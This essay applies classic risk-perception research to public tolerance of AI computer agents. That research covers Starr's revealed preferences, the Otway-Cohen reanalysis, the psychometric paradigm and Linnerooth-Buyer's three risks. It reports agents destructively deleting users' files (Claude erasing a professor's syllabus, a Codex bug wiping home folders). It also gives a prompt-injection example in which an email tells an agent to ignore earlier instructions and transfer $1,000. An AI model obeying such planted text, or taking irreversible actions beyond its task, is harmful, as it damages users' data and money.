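# What Risk-Perception Research Predicts About Public Tolerance of Autonomous Computer Agents

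## Computer agents and the study of perceived risk

A computer agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer using its programs, files and accounts, with some freedom to choose the steps. It opens spreadsheets, fills in forms and sends messages, while a chatbot answers in text and leaves the user to act. As of late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offer such agents to the public, and Microsoft has tested its own in Windows.

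Risk perception is people's judgement of how dangerous something is. Psychologists took up the subject in the 1970s, after much of the public had turned against nuclear power stations that most engineers considered safe. When they asked people to rate hazards, the ratings seemed to depend not only on the death toll but also on whether people choose the hazard, whether they can control it, how many people it could harm at once and how new it is. The typical hazards in those studies could kill, whereas a computer agent mostly threatens files, money and privacy. Whether the findings apply to agents depends partly on what agents do on a computer.

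### One task, step by step

A user might ask a computer agent to do a small household job, such as finding the overspent categories in a budget spreadsheet and entering them in a form on a website where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes both steps as typical uses.

The agent first needs a way in. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first, meaning a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. Failing that, it uses a web browser. Only when neither will do does it work the screen itself, which is slower and more error-prone. On the screen the job runs in a cycle:

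1. Reading. The agent takes a screenshot of the spreadsheet, which also captures anything else on display.
2. Choosing. The model picks the next action, say scrolling down to the totals, and the spot on the screen where it should happen. The first version of Claude to do this, in 2024, counted pixels across and down to place the cursor, as described in Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*.
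3. Acting. Ordinary software passes the click or keystroke to the computer.
4. Checking. The agent takes another screenshot, and the model works out from it whether the action succeeded and whether anything remains to be done. If so, the cycle starts again.

Programmers call this cycle the "agent loop", the term used in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. The loop repeats without user input until the model returns a final answer.

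A model can report success on a job that failed, so OpenAI builds a separate check into the sample programs it publishes for developers. In one sample, the model opens the details on a made-up parcel-collection page and reports the locker number. The program around the model allows only screenshots and a left click on the control that reveals the details, stops after six requests, and checks the page itself before accepting the answer. Another sample fills in a fictional booking and asks the user to approve it before submitting it. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends a different technique, in which the model writes short scripts that can combine several clicks into one step. This presumably gives a watching user fewer chances to step in.

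Many users will not watch the agent work anyway, because it can be slow. When Barry Collins tried ChatGPT's agent in July 2026 for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, it took two and a half minutes to open a blank page in the design program InDesign and another ten minutes to produce a credible magazine cover.

### What the agent may see and touch

OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that on a Mac, an agent needs the operating system's Screen Recording permission to see the screen and its Accessibility permission to click and type. The agent also requests approval for each app, unless the user has already chosen "Always allow" for that app. In a browser where the user is signed in, the agent uses the user's logins, and websites may treat its clicks and form submissions as the user's own.

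Approving an app gives users less precise control than approving each action. Anthropic states that no sandbox, or sealed-off area, separates Claude from the apps on the screen. The company blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can block others. Even so, a click on a link in an approved email program can open the Chrome browser when the user never approved Chrome.

Users also choose how often the agent stops to ask for approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes a manual mode, an automatic mode in which Claude reviews each action for safety, and a mode in which actions run without approval or safety checks. Permanently deleting files is supposed to trigger a prompt in every mode. ChatGPT has similar settings for the computer as a whole, from default permissions through automatic review to full access. For connected services, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions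 in ChatGPT* singles out actions that affect another service, expose sensitive information or are difficult to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a record, changing who can see a file or buying something.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes another approach in a Windows preview. The agent has its own Windows account, so its actions can be distinguished from the user's. It can request access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, and the user can choose to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

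### What can go wrong, and what can be undone

Deleted files are the most obvious harm. In November 2026, Claude was assigned to renumber pages and deleted a year of lecture notes and a current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The files were recovered from Dropbox, an online storage service.

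Earlier in the year OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model was deleting files in Codex, its coding agent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, explained the cause in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The model had tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder, to create a temporary directory, but had deleted the home folder by mistake. The deletions happened most often when full access was on and the protections were off. OpenAI had patched the fault by 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

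In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student reported losing 700 gigabytes after asking Codex to clear unneeded files from one project folder. The student was waiting for a new hard drive before trying recovery software. This is one person's account, but the student and Baude suffered much the same error, and their outcomes differed because only Baude had a copy the agent couldn't reach.

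Other harms are harder to reverse. A shop may refund an unwanted purchase, but a user can't undo a message that someone has already read. Leaked data is even worse, because a user can change a stolen password but not a medical history. In all these cases, Anthropic holds the user responsible for what Claude did on their behalf.

Any of these harms can result from prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in a web page, file or message for an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one message might tell the agent to ignore earlier instructions and transfer $1,000. If the attack works, the agent makes the transfer. According to Anthropic, an attack requires that the agent can both read material from outside the sources the user trusts and take actions that could hurt the user. Removing either ability makes an attack much harder, but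 an agent with neither is of little use. Microsoft lists data theft and malware installation among the possible results. Safeguards include scanning for planted text and, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that these safeguards remove the risk.

Computer agents can expose people who never installed them. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what other people wrote, and its screenshots can capture their personal details. Anthropic advises against using it in apps that hold other people's information. A related feature, Computer History, lets ChatGPT refer back to a user's recent activity across apps and websites. OpenAI launched it in August 2026 and leaves it off by default, according to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*. OpenAI tells users to pause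 it during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed. Those people get no approval prompt, so this protection depends entirely on whether the user follows the advice.

How often do agents do something that nobody can take back? For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company had Claude classify 998,481 single actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. These figures are reassuring up to a point. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of everything, so household paperwork may look different. And a share of actions is not a share of tasks. At 0.8%, a task of fifty actions would contain 0.4 irreversible ones on average. (Irreversible doesn't mean harmful,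 of course. Most emails that an agent sends are presumably emails that somebody wanted sent.)

### Three questions with three answers

"How risky is it?" is a question about perceived risk, which is how risky people judge an activity or technology to be. "How much risk is acceptable?" is about the level of risk that people say would be low enough to need no further action. "Will people use it or permit it?" is about tolerance, which is the willingness to use a technology or let others use it at its present level of risk.

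How risky people think something is, how safe they think it should be, and whether they use it are separate questions. A commuter may rate driving as fairly dangerous, say that the roads ought to be much safer, and drive to work the next morning. In the TechFinitive review, Collins called the risks of giving ChatGPT full access immense and refused to do it, but would let the agent use any app for one specific job, with the default prompts switched on, and withdraw the permission afterwards. A survey that asked only whether agents are risky would miss that willingness to use one. Someone else may think an agent perfectly safe and have no use for it. People may also use agents themselves without wanting others to, as when a manager runs one at home but forbids it on the office machines.

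Sales of agents can therefore rise even when many people tell pollsters they are worried and buyers consider the present risk unacceptable.

Researchers study such preferences in two ways. They infer revealed preferences from what people or societies do, as the engineer Chauncey Starr did in his 1969 study of the risks that society tolerates, and they learn expressed preferences by asking people. People may not act on their stated preferences once they have a useful product, and their behavior can be hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by a user's 750th session the figure was over 40%. The company takes this as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that the product asks about every action by default and that some users are simply changing a setting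 they dislike. The increase could also come from people who trust the agent no more than before and are tired of clicking "allow".

### Four characteristics of a hazard

The characteristics at issue here are voluntariness, controllability, catastrophic potential and unfamiliarity. The hazards in the table are illustrations, not survey results.

| Characteristic | Meaning | An everyday hazard that is high on it | An everyday hazard that is low on it |
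| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntariness | How far those exposed to a risk have chosen it | Skiing | Breathing traffic fumes |
| Controllability | How far an exposed person can avoid harm by skill or care | Using a kitchen knife | Flying as a passenger |
| Catastrophic potential | How far a hazard can harm many people at once | Piped gas in a block of flats | Climbing a ladder |
| Unfamiliarity | How new a risk is and how little the people exposed to it know about it | A newly approved food additive | Walking down stairs |

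The four do not always occur together. An airline passenger, for example, has chosen the flight but has no control over it. The four also depend on who faces the risk. This matters a good deal for agents, because the user who switched the agent on had much more choice about it than the friend whose messages it reads.

Do these four characteristics predict whether users, the wider public and regulators will tolerate computer agents? And is there any merit in the argument that people who accept the risk of driving ought to accept the smaller risk of an agent? That argument is easy to make but hard to answer on the spot.

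The argument about driving rests on the view that the risks people already accept show how much risk they will bear for a given benefit, and that a new technology that stays below that level should be accepted too. If people reason this way, a user who learns the true size of the risk from agents should come to accept them.

A rival view holds that the character of a risk determines whether people tolerate it. People can accept one risk and reject another of equal size because they chose the first and had the second imposed on them, or because the first is old and the second is new. On this view, giving users more control over an agent should raise tolerance even if the accident rate stays the same.

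Others argue that public tolerance depends on whether people trust the company behind the agent, what benefit they get from it, and how they think society ought to be run. If so, people could accept an agent from one company but reject the same agent, with the same prompts and accident record, from another.

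## The view that accepted risks set the standard

No technology is perfectly safe, so requiring perfect safety would in practice mean a ban. Anyone who doesn't want a ban needs some level of risk to compare a new technology with, and the risks that people already run are the obvious candidate.

There are good arguments for this standard. People's behaviour is better evidence of the risks they will tolerate than their survey answers, because they live with the consequences of what they do. Someone who drives to work every day has bought a car, takes a small chance of dying in it and has had years to change their mind. A stricter standard for new things can also cause deaths. Suppose a new gas heater is twice as safe as the old model, but regulators insist on ten times as safe. Families keep the old heater, and more of them die than if the regulators had required only an improvement. Attention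 is also limited, so a person who worries about a one-in-a-million risk and ignores a one-in-five-thousand risk would probably live longer if they worried about the second instead.

### Starr's numbers

In 1969 Starr, then dean of engineering at UCLA, used public records to find out how much risk American society had accepted, and for how much benefit. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, the method assumes that society has already found a nearly optimal balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes two more assumptions that Starr's paper stated explicitly. The first is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in deaths from technology. The second is that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions. A forecast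 about computer agents depends heavily on the second assumption, because Starr's records are more than half a century older than the agents.

Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure, which allows a weekend of skiing to be compared with a daily commute. For example, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, put American deaths from car accidents at 1 in 5,000 people a year. If the average American spent an hour a day in a car, that rate would equal one death for every 1.8 million hours of travel.

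Starr's estimates of benefits involved more guesswork. Starr measured the benefit of a voluntary activity by the money an average participant spent on it, and that of an involuntary activity by its contribution to a person's income. To value electricity, Starr estimated how much smaller the national economy would be without it, and arrived at about $1,000 per person, almost a quarter of American output per head.

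Starr drew these conclusions:

- People seem willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. Slovic and colleagues illustrate the contrast with skiing and food preservatives.
- Acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be eight times as risky.
- The risk of dying from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. As car travel became safer, more people took it up, and its risk settled slightly below that of disease. Starr thought this level was probably a true judgement by society of how much risk the benefit was worth.

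Starr meant all this as description. In a 1970 letter from UCLA to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, whose newspaper column had discussed the paper, Starr denied having advocated any criteria of social value and called the analysis approximate and exploratory. He also described the count of deaths as the first phase of a fuller study that should include disabilities and other losses. Counting only deaths leaves a serious gap for agents, because an agent that emptied its users' bank accounts would still appear very safe when measured in deaths per hour.

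### The same data, fitted again

Other writers were less careful than Starr, and Otway and Cohen thought some treated his results as "quasi-laws" of human behavior. So they reanalyzed Starr's data to check whether they got the same numbers.

The third-power rule rested partly on data about miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a wage pays for the work, and only a small part for the danger. They estimated the pay for the work at about $2.00 an hour in American coal mining in 1967. When they subtracted that amount, the remaining pay rose almost linearly with risk.

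Subtracting a constant from pay can make a cube law disappear. In an invented example, one mining job pays $2.50 an hour and another pays $3.00 and is twice as dangerous. A 20% rise in pay then goes with a doubling of risk, which looks like almost a fourth-power law. Subtracting $2.00 from each wage leaves extra pay of 50 cents and $1.00, so the extra pay doubles just as the risk does.

Even the straight line may not reflect extra pay for danger. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones but had fewer accidents. In 1971, Connolly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and other states and concluded that the data did not support a general relationship.

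Starr's other evidence that accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit was a chart of the risks and benefits of whole activities, with one curve for voluntary risks and one for involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen used a computer to fit both curves. For voluntary activities, they found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would allow about 3.5 times the risk, much less than the eight times that Starr's cube implies.

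The involuntary curve had weaker support. It rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so the position of that point along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted a line to the other three, risk now rose with about the sixth power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would allow about 64 times the risk.

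The factor of 1,000 depends on these exponents. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit for both kinds of activity, the two risks differ by the same factor at every level of benefit. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, involuntary risk rises much faster and the gap closes as benefit increases. The table shows this, assuming for illustration that voluntary risks start at 1,000 times the involuntary level.

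| Benefit, as a multiple of the starting level | Voluntary risk as a multiple of involuntary risk, if both exponents are 3 | The same ratio, if the exponents are 1.8 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 54 |
| 5 | 1,000 | about 1.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 0.06 |

At five times the starting benefit, people would accept almost no more risk from things they chose than from things imposed on them. At ten times, they would accept more risk from the imposed things, which is hard to believe. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical ratio drawn from these data "would seem speculative".

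Otway and Cohen didn't put much faith in their own exponents either. With only three points, moving one changes the whole curve, and the points were easy to move. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, but Otway and Cohen reached only about $100 by starting from the output of the utilities that supply it. They didn't argue that their figure was better, but a tenfold disagreement about one point is enough to make their sixth-power relationship as doubtful as Starr's cubic one.

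Starr's chart puts motor vehicles on the involuntary curve, which complicates using driving as the standard for agents. That classification is defensible, since many commuters have no other way to get to work, but plenty of people would call driving a choice. Suppose the factor of 1,000 were correct after all. If driving is involuntary and using an agent is voluntary, people should accept an agent 1,000 times as risky as driving for the same benefit. If driving is voluntary, and the person at risk is a friend whose messages the agent reads without asking, the agent should have to be 1,000 times safer than driving. The permitted risk for the same agent differs by a factor of a million between those two cases.

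Starr's reading of the growth in car travel has a different weakness. Car travel grew about sevenfold while Americans' inflation-adjusted disposable income grew about fourfold, and Otway and Cohen suggest that more people drove because more of them could afford a car. They don't claim to have proved this, but the possibility is enough to undermine the inference that people had weighed the danger and found it acceptable. People may also have misjudged the danger at the time, and accident records can't show what they believed.

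So the numbers are not usable, but some of the ideas behind them held up better. Otway and Cohen thought it likely that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it. Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys supported Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial, but also found that voluntariness was only one of several characteristics that mattered.

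### Should people worry about different things?

Zeckhauser, of Harvard, and Viscusi, then at Duke University, also want society to compare new risks with old ones. But Starr's method assumes that society has found a sensible balance, whereas Zeckhauser and Viscusi think the balance is badly wrong. They think Americans pay more for safety and get less of it because they overreact to risks that are improbable but vivid, or that come from technologies whose dangers are hard to estimate, and do too little about voluntary risks such as cars and diet.

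Part of their case is that people overestimate rare causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate common ones, such as heart disease. People also have great trouble telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times as large.

Another part concerns how people value risks whose size they know. Imagine that someone is forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but can pay to have one bullet removed. The gun holds three bullets in one version of the game and one in the other. In both versions, removing a bullet cuts the chance of death by one in six. According to economic theory, the player should pay at least as much in the three-bullet game, because money is worth little to someone who may well die. In experiments, people typically offer more to remove the only bullet, because that guarantees survival.

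Makers of computer agents can't offer that guarantee. If people value certainty in the same way, then cutting successful prompt injections from three in a thousand tasks to two would impress them less than cutting them from one to zero, even though each improvement prevents the same number of attacks. The companies may therefore get less public credit than their improvements deserve.

Zeckhauser and Viscusi see a similar bias in government. New technologies often face much stricter rules than old ones with familiar risks. The US Food and Drug Administration worries more about letting in a harmful drug than about keeping out a useful one, partly because the victims of a bad drug are easier to see than the people a missing drug would have helped. The same could easily happen with agents, because newspapers report failures like Baude's deleted syllabus but not routine successes like expenses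 done in ten minutes.

They prefer to give people better information and let them choose, but they caution that too many warnings overload people, who may then ignore them all. They also admit that some risks are hard to learn about. If the annual risk of a process is estimated at about 1 in 10 million, discovering that the estimate was ten times too low would take years of widespread observation, and the process may change before anyone has enough experience of it. AI companies replace their models long before that much observation could accumulate.

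### Linnerooth-Buyer's reply

Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) argues in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* that economists' own principles don't require a government to save as many lives as it can with the money available. That would be the right goal for a government that wants to serve people if their views of risk only needed correcting. Benefit-cost analysis assumes that each person is the best judge of their own welfare, and values a safety measure by what people would pay for it. This favors saving the most lives only if people care about nothing except their odds of survival. If they also care about other features of a risk, the analysis has to count those.

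To show what else they might care about, she describes three risks, each facing a group of 1,000 people:

- Risk A: each person separately runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. They might be people with high cholesterol, or dangerous drivers.
- Risk B: there is a 1 in 10 chance that something exposes the whole group to a 1 in 100 chance of death each. Otherwise nobody is in any extra danger. A release of radioactive material would be a case of this kind.
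- Risk C: there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a disaster kills all 1,000 people. Otherwise nobody dies.

Each risk has an expected death toll of one and gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A person who cared only about surviving would pay the same to eliminate any of them. Yet many people would rather face risk A, and Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes two reasons for this. Some people object to large numbers of deaths from one cause, while others object to a single chance event deciding everyone's fate and would rather each person's fate be decided separately.

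She thinks economists have judged these two attitudes the wrong way round. They usually accept that a dislike of large death tolls can be rational, but it is ethically awkward because it seems to make a life worth more when others die too. The dislike of a shared throw is easier to defend ethically, yet economists too often dismiss it as irrational. She concludes that inconsistency in people's private choices about risk is no reason to exclude their concerns from public policy.

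Computer agents could produce all three patterns, with lost files in place of deaths. Risk A would be 1,000 users each running a separate 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent misunderstands them and deletes a folder. Risk B would be a new version of the model with a 1 in 10 chance of a hidden fault that would affect 1 user in 100. Risk C would be a flaw that let one attacker reach everyone's files on the same day. A company that published only the expected loss per user would report the same figure for all three. Ordinary road accidents are mostly like risk A, so comparing agents with driving is most natural when an agent's failures are unconnected.

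Linnerooth-Buyer's reply counters only part of Zeckhauser and Viscusi's case. People who overestimate how many deaths tornadoes cause are mistaken, and no theory of preferences makes their error a reasonable concern. However, people can dislike a shared fate without making that mistake about the figures. Accurate figures on the risks of agents should therefore reassure people who have overestimated the danger, but there is no reason to expect them to reassure people who object to the kind of danger it is.

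### The argument from driving

Applied to computer agents, the view that accepted risks set the standard gives a short argument:

1. Driving has a known death rate.
2. People accept that risk.
3. The expected harm from using a computer agent is smaller.
4. Consistency therefore requires people who accept driving to accept the agent.

The claim that people accept the risk of driving relies on Starr's method, because it treats the fact that people drive as proof that they find the danger acceptable. Zeckhauser and Viscusi would be uneasy about using the risk of driving as a standard. They list cars among the risks that society neglects, and someone who followed their advice could become consistent by demanding safer roads.

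The argument also leaves out benefits, which were half of Starr's study. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, an agent that is a tenth as useful as a car has to be a thousand times safer. With Otway and Cohen's exponent of 1.8, it has to be about 63 times safer. Neither number deserves much trust, but both imply that being somewhat safer than a car is not enough for an agent that is much less useful than one.

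Comparisons like this one can also fail to persuade people even when the numbers are right. Zeckhauser and Viscusi point out that few people would leave a baby asleep at home while they took a ten-minute drive, even though the risk of a car crash is much greater than the risk at home. They attribute this to regret, which is worse when a person has broken a social norm. A parent who heard the statistics would presumably still take the baby along.

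The argument depends only on the size of the harm. If people find the argument convincing, whether or not they ought to, learning that an agent is less harmful than driving should be as reassuring to the friend whose messages it reads as to the user who switched it on.

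## The view that the character of a risk decides how it is judged

The rival view predicts that the friend will be harder to reassure than the user, because only the user chose the agent and can switch it off.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from questionnaires. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey of 76 people from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. Starr had inferred the acceptable level of risk from accident records, and they wanted to ask people directly. In their method, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on numerical scales, and researchers analyze the ratings to find which characteristics go with perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey with nearly the same wording in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), so we can check which results have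 lasted.

### How the survey works

The survey covers 30 activities and technologies, among them skiing, surgery, handguns, food coloring and nuclear power. It has three parts.

1. Risk or benefit. Some people put the 30 items in order of risk, and others put them in order of benefit. Those judging risk think only about the chance of dying, but they count everybody's deaths, so the risk of electricity includes the miners who dig the coal. They give the least risky item a 10 and score the others against it. An item that seems twice as risky gets a 20.
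2. Acceptable risk. Everyone then decides whether each item is too risky, acceptable as it is, or safer than it needs to be. Anyone who finds an item too risky writes down how many times safer it would have to be, and anyone who thinks it could be riskier writes down how many times riskier.
3. Characteristics. Everyone rates all 30 items on nine seven-point scales.

The answers about acceptable risk give each item a risk adjustment factor, which is how many times safer it would have to be to become acceptable. A factor of 4 means four times safer, 1 means the current risk is acceptable, and 0.5 means the item could be twice as risky. Dividing an item's perceived risk by its factor gives its acceptable level of risk. Surgery, for example, had a perceived risk of 45 and a factor of 3.4 in the newer survey, so its acceptable level was about 13. Pesticides had a perceived risk of 31 and a factor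 of 0.7, so their acceptable level was about 44.

The table shows the nine scales, with the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber report for two very different hazards.

| Characteristic | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means | Skiing | Nuclear power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Timing of death or injury | Immediate | Delayed | 2.1 | 4.4 |
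| Knowledge among those exposed | Known precisely | Not known | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge in science | Known precisely | Not known | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Control through skill or care | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Newness | New | Old | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Catastrophic potential | Kills people one at a time | Kills many at once | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Dread | People can think about it calmly | People dread it | 2.2 | 5.3 |
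| Severity | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 3.8 | 5.7 |

On most of the scales, a high number means that a hazard has a worrying quality, but on the scales for control and newness it means that the hazard is controllable or old.

### From nine scales to two factors

The nine ratings overlap a lot. Researchers measure the overlap with a correlation, which runs from 1 (two ratings rise together perfectly) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). In the newer survey, the correlation between involuntariness and controllability was −0.80, so the hazards that people thought others had imposed on them were mostly the ones they thought they couldn't control.

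Factor analysis is a way of summarizing ratings that overlap. Suppose a school gives its pupils nine tests. Pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in geometry, and good spellers are usually good readers, so two numbers per pupil, one for mathematics and one for language, might hold most of the information in the nine marks. Each number is a weighted average of the marks. For hazards, a computer finds the weighted average of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the variation between the 30 items. It then finds a second, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. The researchers name each average based on the scales that weigh most heavily in it.

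Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two such factors captured 84% of the variation, and that a third would have added only 6%. Unknown risk mainly combines newness, delayed harm and lack of knowledge. Dread risk mainly combines dread, catastrophic potential and lack of control. Each hazard has a score on both factors, so researchers can plot hazards as points on a map.

The factors vary between surveys even though their names stay the same. In the 1978 results, voluntariness and control both belonged almost entirely to unknown risk. In the newer survey, control had moved to dread risk, and voluntariness was split evenly between the two. The claim that people fear "dread risks" is therefore partly about control when it is based on the newer survey, but hardly about control when it is based on the 1978 results.

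Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) extended the map to 18 characteristics and 81 hazards, including caffeine, microwave ovens, genetic engineering and nerve gas accidents. The dread factor now also included threats to future generations and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Dread was the more important factor. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted. If this carries over to computer agents, demand for rules should depend on how much people dread them. People might then demand little regulation of an agent that quite often deletes a folder.

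### Lay people and experts

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compares the League members with students, experts, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. The table shows how the four groups ranked some of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest.

| Item | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
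| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Spray cans | 14 | 13 | 23 | 26 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing. Lay people's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately, and not just because they didn't know the numbers. Slovic and colleagues note that when researchers asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, their estimates were fairly similar to the technical ones. But their ratings of "risk" differed from their own estimates of deaths, so they must have been considering something else as well.

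Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. Respondents saw X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful, and rated them as far less risky. The researchers also asked how many people each technology would kill in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with about a one in two million chance of it happening in a given year. The numbers aren't quite comparable, because "prompt" leaves out people who die of cancer years later, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

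Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, thought that both lay people and experts could make large errors. People judge an event as likely if they can easily remember or imagine it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The two American newspapers they discuss carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Reassurance can backfire for the same reason. An engineer who lists every way radioactive waste could escape from a salt bed, to explain that each is improbable, may leave the audience amazed at how many there are. AI companies that publish long lists of unlikely agent failures run the same risk.

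Experts are often too sure of themselves. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. An official review concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error. Slovic and colleagues expected the disagreement to last, because people interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. Some people thought the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor proved that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others thought it proved that the safety systems worked.

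Experts sometimes worry more than lay people do. The experts ranked X-rays 7th in risk and the League members ranked them 22nd, presumably because the harm is familiar and undramatic. Either group could be the more worried one about agents. Security specialists who work on prompt injection may well rate an agent as riskier than users who have only seen it fill in forms.

### The same survey, 35 years later

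Fox-Glassman and Weber collected their data in August 2013 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept 75 American participants after dropping eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of these, 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits.

The order of the hazards barely changed between 1978 and 2013, with a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. This consistency is impressive because the League members were a fairly uniform group from one state, while the later participants came from all over the country.

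Some hazards did move on the map. In 1978 nuclear power was extreme on both factors. By 2013 it had become more familiar, ranking only 10th of the 30 on unknown risk, but people still gave it the second-highest risk score, after handguns. Spray cans also became less unknown, and their rating for catastrophic potential fell by more than a point. Fox-Glassman and Weber connect this with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out the ozone-damaging gases used in spray cans. Vaccinations and school football became both more dreaded and more unknown. The researchers had too few participants to test any of these changes statistically, and they offer their explanations as guesses. But the examples count against the idea that agents will become acceptable simply because people get used to them.

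### Perceived risk is easier to predict than acceptable risk

Other results from 1978 did not replicate in 2013. In the original survey, people wanted greater reductions in risk for things they considered riskier. The correlation between perceived risk and the risk adjustment factor was 0.75 among people who rated benefits first and 0.66 among those who rated risks first. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from chance with 30 items. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet on average people wanted them to be hardly any safer.

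Participants also called the present risk too high less often, in only about a quarter of all judgments in 2013 compared with half in 1978. The 1978 participants accepted somewhat more risk from things they thought beneficial, as Starr would have predicted, but the 2013 participants did not.

Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest several reasons why people were more content. Many of the hazards had become less deadly, and the League members may have had stricter standards to begin with. Neither reason explains why perceived risk stopped predicting how much improvement people wanted. Perhaps many Americans think guns are dangerous but accept the danger as a condition of being allowed to own one.

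The 2013 adjustment factors may be unreliable, though. On average, the people who rated the risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but nuclear power only 2.5 times safer. These averages are geometric means, which are meant to limit the influence of extreme answers. If a third of the group wanted safer skiing and the rest were content, that third must typically have asked for it to be nearly 1,800 times safer to produce an average of 12. Either some people gave extreme answers or something went wrong with the data. Taken literally, the figures also reverse the usual illustration of Starr's rule about voluntary risks, because the acceptable level comes out at 2.4 for skiing and 15.1 for food preservatives. Researchers should repeat this part of the survey with more people before anyone relies on it.

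Even so, in the 2013 results, acceptable risk was much harder to predict than perceived risk. Scores on the two factors explained about 60% of the variation in perceived risk between the 30 items, but only about 21% in the acceptable level of risk. Adding perceived benefit to the formula improved neither prediction. Participants also agreed less about how much safer the items should be than about how risky they were.

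For each extra unit of unknown risk, predicted perceived risk fell by about 4.5 points and the predicted acceptable level fell by about 3.2. So people judged less familiar hazards to be less risky but seemed to hold them to a stricter standard.

The stricter standard probably results from how the acceptable level is calculated. That level is perceived risk divided by the adjustment factor, so it falls whenever perceived risk falls, even if people want the same improvement as before. The formulas give an average hazard a perceived risk of 35.3 and an acceptable level of 24.2, a ratio of 1.46. One more unit of unknown risk lowers the two figures to about 30.8 and 21.1, and the ratio is still 1.46. One more unit of dread raises them to about 39.7 and 26.8, a ratio of 1.48. This check is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that neither unknown risk nor dread was strongly related to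 how much safer people wanted things to be.

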